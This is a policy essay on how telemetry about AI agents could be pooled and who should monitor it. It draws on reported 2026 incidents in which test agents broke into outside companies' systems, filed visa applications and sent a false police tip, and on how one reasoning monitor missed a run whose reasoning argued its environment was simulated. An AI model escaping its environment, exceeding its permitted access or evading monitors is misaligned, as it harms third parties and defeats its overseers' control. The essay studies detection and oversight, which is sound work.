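# Who should run shared monitoring of AI agents, and under what rules

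## What agents record, who holds the records, and what sharing them would mean

Shared monitoring of AI agents means pooling companies' records of what agents do, so that somebody can see activity that no single company sees in full. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and services, with little human direction. An agent that books travel or repairs software may use the systems of half a dozen companies in one job, and each company keeps only a partial record. The main candidates to do the monitoring are each AI provider for its own agents, an industry-run exchange, a government monitor, and a body independent of both industry and government. The choice became pressing in the summer of 2026, when one AI company after another disclosed that agents under test had entered the systems of outside organisations, in several cases months before anyone noticed.

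### Who holds which record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the companies behind an agent by role. The developer builds the system. The deployer runs it and serves it to users, and may be a different company from the developer, as when Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products. The compute provider, usually a cloud company, supplies and maintains the machines. A tool provider runs an outside service that the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site. One company can fill several of these roles.

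Telemetry means the records that a running system automatically produces about what it does, such as its model calls, tool calls and network requests. Because these records are automatic, they are plentiful and most go unread.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel near a conference, pay for it with a company card and put the dates in a calendar. The job takes a few minutes and leaves records in at least five places.

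| Record | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's request and the agent's replies | Deployer |
| Model calls | The text that enters the model at each step and the text that comes out, including any written reasoning | Deployer, and the developer if the deployer rents the model |
| Tool calls | Each request to the hotel site, the card processor and the calendar, with the answer | Deployer |
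| Booking log | Searches, the reservation, the account and the network address behind it | Hotel site |
| Payment record | Amount, merchant, card and time | Card processor |
| Calendar log | The new entry and the account that made it | Calendar provider |
| Machine and network records | When the agent's machine ran, which addresses it contacted, how much data it moved | Cloud provider |

The deployer has by far the widest view. Chan and colleagues write that a deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, whereas a tool provider sees only the part that reaches its own service. The deployer could in principle keep all the inputs too, but it may choose not to collect or store them to protect users' privacy, so they may be missing when someone needs them. The cloud company sees traffic from a great many customers, but where that traffic is encrypted it can tell only that a connection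 took place, not what was sent. The hotel site's operator may not know that an agent made its guest's booking.

Two complications leave further gaps in the records. Some users run an agent themselves on a rented machine, so it has no deployer in the usual sense. For large operations of this kind, Chan and colleagues see the compute provider as a potentially important partner in oversight. Agents can also start other agents, by calling copies of themselves or programming new ones, and Chan and colleagues note a lack of methods for detecting this. Even the deployer may then be unable to link the records from a single job.

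### Three ways to make agents visible

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and propose three kinds of measures to obtain it.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows an agent is involved and, in some designs, which one. It extends the older idea of a watermark, a hidden mark in AI-generated text, images or audio. A watermark wouldn't help a hotel site that receives only a booking request, but an identifier would be attached to the request itself.

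Real-time monitoring analyzes an agent's activity as it happens, while activity logs are records kept for later examination. Both can use the same telemetry. A live monitor can halt the agent or call a person before the next step, but it can only use the steps so far, and every false alarm interrupts a legitimate job. Logs can't stop an agent, but they let investigators ask questions nobody had thought of at the time and compare sessions that ran weeks apart. Storing and protecting logs takes work and money, which are wasted if nobody ever searches them.

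Sharing records could also help reveal harms other than break-ins. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and selects job candidates over a long period. A bias in its choices might be hard to find in one employer's records and become apparent only across many employers. They also point to harms that arise between agents, citing the automated trading programs of the 2010 flash crash as a precedent. A company might not find either kind of harm in its own log, however carefully it reads it.

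The paper calls for more work on how the measures would function and how they would affect privacy and the concentration of power. It does not recommend adopting them immediately. That position was easy to defend in 2024 because agents still struggled with simple tasks.

### The incidents of 2026

The first of the year's cases to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had entered part of its production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Their log of more than 17,000 events was enough to reconstruct the timeline in hours, but they could not establish whose model the agent used.

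OpenAI held the other part of the record. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models had left their test environment during internal security evaluations run with reduced safeguards. One OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet against the rules as early as late May. The managers who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not learn the significance of that sighting, and the evaluations resumed. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI made its part of the record public the next day.

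The match came four days after the victim's announcement. The earlier weeks of delay occurred between teams inside OpenAI, and an arrangement among companies would have prevented that delay only if it had also changed what OpenAI's staff told each other.

On 28 July, OpenAI said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in separate evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 July that the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud firm, had confirmed that an account there had been compromised. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

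OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published the report on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything, although one of the three affected organisations was a security company.

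In this case, the logs had existed for months. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of them among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company later estimated that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so there was time for monitoring to work.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It was in a further set of transcripts that turned up in August, while staff were assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic's disclosure, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, describes a much wider second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The company also tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A set of monitors that review the models'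 written reasoning after the fact would have missed one of the three incidents, because the reasoning in that run contained long arguments that the surroundings were simulated.

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments supplied by the evaluation firm Irregular, which other laboratories also used. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that one faulty test "involved a few of our customers". Google was one of them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it told the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, and said it had contacted the companies. Sabin also reports that Meta's models were involved in similar breaches, but gives no date.

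Irregular was involved in the problems of several competing laboratories, which put it in roughly the position a shared monitor would occupy. Yet by Anthropic's account, neither company knew of the fault until the July review. Irregular's position was of no use until somebody looked for problems, but word then reached the other laboratories within days.

Some cases arose outside AI companies' own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions on the live internet by Claude Mythos 5, a model it was evaluating. In the autumn, a private individual's agent caused a data breach at WorkOS, which sells sign-in and security services to software developers. WorkOS noticed on 30 October that someone was retrieving customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. Bot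 Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first access to 25 October and the company's disclosure of the breach to 2 November. On 6 November, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explained that a security researcher's agent had left its test environment. WorkOS learned this after the researcher came forward, and might otherwise still be treating the episode as an ordinary theft.

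These cases are poor evidence about how often agents in everyday use break into systems. Nearly all of the agents were taking security tests with their usual safeguards off, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The sample also favours companies that searched their records and published what they found. The cases are better evidence about detection. Two organisations failed to notice an intruder, two others (Hugging Face and WorkOS) noticed one but could not tell on their own where it had come from, and at least two developers held the relevant records for weeks or months without recognising their significance. The laboratories' incidents happened in testing, so a pool that collected telemetry only from agents in customers' hands would have received nothing about them from the laboratories.

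### Four degrees of sharing

"Sharing telemetry" can mean anything from sending a page of prose to handing over a permanent copy of all the records. We can separate four degrees of sharing by how much information leaves the company that collected it.

The least demanding form of sharing is an incident report, a written account of what happened, to whom and when. Hugging Face published one on 16 July. Such reports expose very little about uninvolved users, and the summer of 2026 is decent evidence that they work, because OpenAI's announcement led directly to Anthropic's review, which led Irregular to warn the other laboratories. But reports are slow and depend on somebody noticing the incident. For example, nobody could have reported the January incident before August.

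An indicator is a technical clue to harmful activity, such as an address or a pattern of requests, that others can search for. The recipient searches its own logs, so only the indicator has to be shared. Anthropic did this on a small scale when one of its incidents involved PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and it sent indicators to the PyPI team. Companies can share indicators within minutes, but an indicator stops working as soon as the activity moves to another address or changes its pattern. A company also has no indicators to share if it hasn't detected any harmful activity.

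The next degree of sharing is the flagged session, the record of one stretch of an agent's work that a monitor or a person has picked out as suspicious. Recipients can read the instructions, replies and tool calls in order, so they can judge intent and context, which indicators don't allow. They also receive whatever the user typed or uploaded. The closest 2026 case is Anthropic's agreement with METR, which gives a single outside investigator access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks. That agreement is a private contract, not a shared pool, but the material is the same. The weakness of this degree is that recipients see only the sessions that were flagged. The transcripts that Anthropic's July search overlooked, for example, would never have been shared.

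With a continuous stream, the contributor sends all its telemetry as the system produces it, flagged or not, and the operator of the pool searches it. Of the four options, only this one would let the operator find a pattern that no contributor had suspected. It also requires the most trust. Hugging Face used its own machines to analyse an intrusion it had suffered, and counted it a benefit that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it had left the company. A company that streamed its telemetry would give up that benefit every day, even when there was no emergency.

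Anthropic's second search began with 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, and a closer reading identified four incidents. At that scale, sharing a stream would mean sending the operator something like 481 million transcripts, sharing flagged sessions something like 9.2 million (or far fewer, with a stricter filter), and sharing incident reports about four. The transcripts in that search were mostly the company's own test and training records. Sessions from paying customers would contain personal and commercial secrets, so how much to share has to be settled together with who at the operator may open what.

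### An agent, a cloud and two companies

In this invented example, provider A serves a general-purpose agent to businesses and runs it on machines rented from cloud B. A small wholesaler asks the agent to compare suppliers' prices. On Monday night, after failing to find a public price list, the agent tries to enter the systems of company C, a parts supplier, which block every attempt. On Wednesday it gets into the systems of company D, a freight firm, and copies a file of customer records along with the prices. The wholesaler had not asked the agent to enter either company's systems.

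A has a record of the session, including the requests to C and D. But customers' agents routinely sign in to suppliers, and A cannot tell whether this wholesaler had permission. It also doesn't know what the file contained or whose it was. B knows that one rented machine contacted two outside addresses and that a fair amount of data came back from the second. C has a record of a burst of refused sign-ins from an address that belongs to B. Its staff block the address on Tuesday morning and do not look into it further. D has a record of one successful sign-in, which looks routine, and an employee wonders about the size of the download only nine days later. C and D don't know about each other's trouble, cannot tell that the visitor was an agent, and have no reason to contact A.

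With incident reports, the others would hear from D some time after the ninth day. If companies exchanged indicators, C could circulate the address on Tuesday, giving D a day to block it, but only if someone at C thought a few refused sign-ins were worth reporting. A could send the session if its monitor had flagged it, though the reader would still need C or D to confirm that the agent had no right to be there. A continuous stream from all four would give the operator all the evidence by Wednesday, mixed in with the records of A's and B's other customers, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. If the agent's requests had carried an identifier, C would have known on Tuesday morning which provider to call.

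## The case for leaving monitoring with each provider

Letting each provider go on monitoring its own agents requires no new institution. A provider is the company that serves an agent to customers, so it is the deployer and often the developer too. People who favour this arrangement can accept that the incidents of 2026 were serious and still argue that each company should monitor its own agents better and tell others what it learns, without handing over its records. The premises come mostly from security agencies and practitioners who were writing about how to secure agents, so the argument against pooling records has to be pieced together from their work.

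### Seeing the agent and stopping it

A deployer has the widest view of an agent and also controls the software that carries out its next step, so it can pause the agent as soon as a monitor raises an alarm. The operator of a pool would get a copy of the same records a little later, and would then have to find someone at the company with the authority to act. That delay may not matter much for a run that lasts a day, but it matters a great deal when an agent can copy a file in seconds. The newest official advice also stresses speed. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on 3 December on containing such intrusions sooner.

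The deployer also knows more about what the agent was supposed to do. In May 2026, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to compare an agent's current goals with an approved baseline, and to cut its permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Both steps depend on details of the deployment, such as which accounts the customer let the agent use. An outside operator would have to learn those details for every customer of every contributor.

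But a deployer can see only what happens in its own system. The six agencies themselves warn that tools may act outside the area a company monitors, and that local logs rarely give full visibility.

### What providers have promised their customers

Businesses pass contracts, source code and staff records through agents, and many chose their provider partly for its data retention terms. In 2025, OpenAI kept the inputs and outputs of businesses that built on its models for up to 30 days by default, but offered zero retention to approved customers. Anthropic offered the same to some business customers.

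OpenAI has defended such promises in public. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, objected that the demand conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The order didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements. A pool fed by a continuous stream would also keep records that providers had promised to delete, but it would do so every day and would give them to a recipient the customer hadn't chosen. A provider can't send records it doesn't keep, and if it copied each session to the operator before deleting its own copy, the promise to delete would mean very little.

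Companies can rewrite contracts and legislators can override them, so contract terms make shared monitoring harder but do not rule it out. Short retention periods also make it harder for providers to do the monitoring themselves, because a provider that deletes sessions quickly has to catch nearly all incidents as they happen. Anthropic could find incidents months later only because it still had the test transcripts. If those had been custom sessions deleted after 30 days, the search would have found nothing.

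### A store worth robbing

The six agencies point out that agent systems already attract thieves, because they bring together users' prompts, company documents and the secret keys that software uses to sign in to other services. They were describing a single organisation's system, but the same reasoning suggests that a shared pool would attract thieves too. The pool would hold the same material from many organisations, including competitors, and one successful break-in would expose all of them. A thief might also learn which behaviour the monitors flag and which they ignore.

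The risk from a breach of a shared pool depends on how much the providers share. Incident reports and indicators contain little that a thief could sell, whereas a continuous stream of monitoring data contains almost everything. The large AI and cloud companies are already attractive targets and would remain so without a pool. The added risk is that a pool creates another copy of the data, held by an organisation with less experience of defending it.

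### The argument from established controls

Many security specialists think the summer's incidents called for familiar measures that the companies had neglected. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects several of their views. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies could monitor what agents do, limit their permissions and detect anomalies, as they would with any other security problem, though they would lose some capability and speed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took the break-ins seriously but complained that people were using them to prop up arguments about the end of humanity.

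Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would persist or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models need machines found only in data centres, so they cannot copy themselves and run elsewhere.

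Tait's point supports provider monitoring to some extent, because if the most dangerous agents can run only on a few companies' machines, those companies are well placed to watch them and switch them off. The point doesn't apply to smaller models that anyone can download, since no provider is watching when somebody runs one on their own computer. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

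The official guidance of May 2026 supports the specialists' general position. It treats AI systems as ordinary IT systems with some added risks, and CISA (2026), announcing it on 1 May, listed fitting agents into existing security frameworks first among its recommendations. What happened over the summer also supports the position. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), security experts say that the companies' test environments lacked both proper technical controls and outside monitoring tools. A stricter network setting might have prevented the problem, which makes a new institution hard to justify.

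However, officials aren't fully confident in existing methods. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. The six agencies concede that security tools for agents have gaps and that rules written for human staff don't always suit agents. The specialists whom Johnson interviewed also criticised the absence of federal oversight and of truly independent review, so their support for established controls gives little support for leaving the companies unsupervised.

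### Ten practices and a longer list

Proponents of this view propose a common standard of conduct instead of a pool. The fullest version so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The ten practices are voluntary and follow the course of an incident.

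| Stage | Practices, in brief | Where information mainly goes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Stays in the company, apart from what outside auditors see |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Stays in the company |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Limiting the activity and shutting it down | Stays in the company |
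| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume | Stays in the company |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties. 9. Notice to government. 10. Publication | Those affected, government agencies and the public |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without being told to, and thereby compromises human oversight or the limits that the company running it set on the task. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

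Some of the advice is specific. Companies should give agents only the access a task needs, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build in a way to stop an agent quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also run drills, score incidents by severity, bring in independent auditors, and open a channel through which outsiders can report trouble. The channel meets a need that a pool might otherwise meet, since a company that notices an unfamiliar agent on its systems needs someone to contact.

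Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The document also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The company therefore investigates using its own records and reports the result.

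The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain agents under test. But according to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that the leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this job because of the volume of data. The operator of a shared pool would have even more data to read and would presumably do the same.

As a substitute for a pool, the practices have two large gaps. They concern training and evaluation, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. They also leave out deliberate misuse. An agent that breaks into a company because a customer told it to has followed instructions, so no control incident has occurred.

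*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, the six-agency guidance of May, covers more of everyday use and addresses vendors and the organisations that use agents as well as developers. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to keep a registry of trusted agents, and to store logs where agents cannot alter them. They also call for several independent monitors that check one another, and for a person to approve any request to delete a log. Security executives interviewed in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) likewise hold that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. They sell security products and services, but the point is sound. If the provider and the customer both watch the agent, one can catch what the other misses, and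 no third party needs the records.

### Threat reports

AI companies also share information through threat reports, which usually describe people they have caught deliberately misusing their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The company disclosed when it had detected the campaign, which sectors the roughly thirty targets belonged to, and how much of the work the group had left to the model. It also said it had banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

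The report did not name the victims or include transcripts or indicators, and several security researchers criticised the lack of indicators. Readers could learn that this kind of misuse occurs and prepare for it, but they could not check the attribution or find out whether the same group had used another provider. Threat reports also cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how much it missed.

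These omissions also make the reports easy to publish, since they expose almost nothing about innocent customers. Companies could close some of the gaps by passing indicators privately to those who need them. The six agencies recommend that organisations compile threat information together with AI developers and governments, and agree on common categories so that findings can be compared across industries. They also observe that industry reports focus on misuse of AI platforms and contain less about threats specific to agents. The October practices on reporting may eventually supply some of that information, but in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, as future work.

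### Late disclosure and a duty to report

The companies' record in 2026 is a strong reason not to trust them to monitor alone. They disclosed several incidents late, and outsiders found some of them first. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

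Defenders of separate monitoring can reply that all this supports a duty to report incidents, which doesn't require companies to pool their records. The existing reporting laws had gaps. GovAI reports that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face incident to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The European Union was notified, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons. GovAI wants legislators to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in testing and internal use, to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require independent investigations of serious cases. None of these changes would require a company to share its everyday records.

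A pending US rule for critical infrastructure provides a model for such a duty. Companies would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. A duty to report is therefore not necessarily quick to arrange either.

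The reply addresses delays between discovery and disclosure, but it does much less to address delays before discovery. Hoefer describes two further episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by days at best. Shortening it further would have required someone to read the records sooner, and defenders of separate monitoring have to show that auditors and better monitors would make the company do that.

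In the invented case of the wholesaler's agent, provider A could have stopped the agent on Monday night, after company C's systems had refused it repeatedly, and no other customer's records would have left A. But this would have happened only if A's monitor treated repeated refusals as a reason to pause and ask the wholesaler about permission. If A let the session run, a duty to report would have helped only after the ninth day, when someone at company D first grew suspicious.

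## The case for an exchange run by industry

Even a provider that monitors its own agents well learns nothing from another provider's mistakes until that provider publishes them. An industry exchange would give companies a permanent place to share such mistakes, under rules they write themselves and without waiting for a law. The main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance released as a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance eight days earlier, and more than 120 organisations had already joined.

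The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* in 2026. According to the proposal, contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face wrote the draft with other members. Hugging Face had itself been a victim of the problem.

### A report from start to finish

Almost anyone who holds part of an agent's record could join the exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists deployers, developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* adds business customers and evaluation providers. Evaluation providers matter because one of them, Irregular, supplied the test environments in which several laboratories' agents misbehaved.

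A member would file a report if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after the company running the AI had begun to suspect the activity was unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a belief that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. The draft was probably written with the summer's disclosures in mind.

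The deadlines come in stages. Most of them appear in Axios' account, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the one for customers.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Files a confidential first report with SAFE |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
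| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Meanwhile the member preserves the evidence: prompts, tool calls, logs, settings, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, human approvals and a full timeline. The member does not have to hand this evidence over, so SAFE as drafted would mostly receive incident reports rather than a stream of telemetry. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, seems to want somewhat more sharing. He compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, and told Axios that security experts could choose better controls with access to the recorder after an accident. Such access would mean letting outsiders read whole sessions.

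SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures. Its reviewers would examine the model and its safeguards, as well as tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers. They would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tool partner had undermined a control the member relied on. A reviewer asking that question in the spring of 2026, with reports from two or three laboratories, would have had good reason to look at Irregular.

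The first report stays confidential, but SAFE might publish more general material: reusable tests, detection rules, model configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. Campus Technology reports that possible recommendations for agents that enter real systems by accident include blocking all outgoing network traffic not expressly allowed and automatically stopping an agent when the limits of its task are unclear. A company could adopt these measures without learning whose accident prompted them.

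The drafters propose that SAFE be neutral and that its governance represent the different groups involved, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". On 2 September the Linux Foundation took over the whole alliance. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes this as Nvidia stepping back so that no single vendor would steer it.

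These are principles, and the hard part will be deciding who gets seats and votes. According to the newsletter of TinyFish, a software vendor, SAFE still lacks a governance structure. Several of the companies that led the drafting sell security products, and SAFE's recommendations could influence what customers buy. The Open Secure AI Alliance also has a position in the commercial argument over open and closed models. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents openly available models as a foundation of secure AI. A laboratory that sells closed models might doubt that such a body would judge its failures fairly, even though the draft would apply the same process to open and closed models.

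### Who has joined

SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the alliance's website listed it as the current request for comments. The Linux Foundation's November newsletter (2026) leads with other agent projects, including a service for verifying agents' identities, and does not include SAFE among its main announcements. This is weak evidence that the exchange had not begun to take reports, since the newsletter would probably have featured it more prominently if it had.

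Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. The most recent report, by The Stack at the handover in September, said that Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral were members but the two laboratories still were not. OpenAI and Anthropic do support Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to critical open-source software, so they seem to have no objection to the foundation as a host. The alliance's stance on open models or the duty to report may put them off, though this is a guess.

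Their absence is a serious weakness, because the two companies' agents caused most of the incidents that became public over the summer. An exchange without them would have to learn about similar incidents from the victims, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing.

### What the frontier developers already share

OpenAI and Anthropic do exchange information through a smaller body, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose other members are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All six signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers:

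- flaws that weaken a model or let people get round its safeguards;
- threats, which here means attempts to gain access to the models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

Recipients may use the material only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving detection. By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. It reports concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the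 members share or whether some give far more than others.

The summer of 2026 was a fair test of this channel, and the result was disappointing. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public announcement in July, which suggests that no useful warning had reached it through the Forum. One of OpenAI's teams had first seen agents breaking the rules in late May. If OpenAI had warned the other five members then, Anthropic could have started searching its records about eight weeks earlier.

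The agreement's scope may be part of the explanation. Its definition of threats covers attacks on models, but the problem that summer was attacks by them. A member could have described an escaped agent as a capability of concern, but that category covers what a model can do and has no obvious place for who was harmed or which supplier was at fault. Membership is another limit, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half the record of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI was in the Forum and Hugging Face was in the alliance.

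The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that a vague mandate produces a flood of low-value material, while a tight one brings together the teams working on a particular problem. It does plan to try sharing with other frontier companies. It also distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, meaning formal notice to an authority, and told a NIST workshop in May that it is not involved in mandatory reporting. It thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because a low threshold for mandatory reporting would bury the serious cases. GovAI wants legislators to make near-miss reporting mandatory. SAFE falls in between, since a company could choose whether to join but would then have to report certain near misses.

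### The precedent in cybersecurity

The closest precedent for these bodies is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector warn each other about attacks. In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged the creation of such centres, and financial companies set up theirs the following year. Health care, energy, information technology and other sectors now have their own. Most are non-profits, and members typically elect the board and pay dues that rise with the member's size.

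Membership dues keep a centre independent of government, but they can exclude those who most need help. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, relied on federal money until the end of September 2025 and then moved to paid membership, so a small town now has to budget for the fee.

Members mark what they share with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of handling rules. Red restricts the information to the individuals who receive it. Amber allows them to pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need to know, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community but not publication, and clear puts no limit on disclosure. A bank can therefore warn its competitors during an attack without making the attack public. The labels have no legal force of their own, so the sender relies on the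 recipients' good behaviour and their wish to keep receiving warnings.

ISACs have lasted for more than 25 years, and members who pay dues every year presumably think they get some benefit. In 2012, when attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, the financial centre raised its alert level, and the banks compared details while the attacks were still going on. But there is little public data on how many attacks the centres prevent, so their survival is better evidence that members are satisfied than that the centres improve security.

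Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) has a better-documented record. The US Department of Homeland Security opened this free service in 2016, following the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so that companies and agencies could exchange indicators automatically. The government runs AIS, so it is an imperfect guide to an industry exchange, but both depend on voluntary contributions. In 2018, only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing indicators, although well over a hundred had signed up to receive them.

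A 2020 audit by the department's inspector general found that participation in the programme and the volume of sharing had grown, but that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on them. A 2024 audit found that participants had fallen from about 300 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent. CISA, the agency in charge, explained that a major federal contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns. The auditors also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Volume had recovered by 2024, but it depended heavily on a few sources.

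Economists had expected this kind of trouble. In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled companies that could share security information, and showed that without added incentives each would try to free-ride on what the others spent. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and the benefits are greater in more competitive industries and for larger firms. Both papers are mathematical arguments, not measurements. The 2018 figure for AIS looks a lot like free-riding, but free-riding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the later collapse, because so much of it came from one large contributor leaving.

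SAFE would partly address free-riding by having its members accept a duty to report, whereas AIS let organisations receive indicators without contributing any. But the duty covers only what a member notices and recognises as an incident, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. SAFE would also be as exposed as AIS to the loss of a large contributor, because a handful of laboratories run the most capable agents, and two of them are already missing from SAFE.

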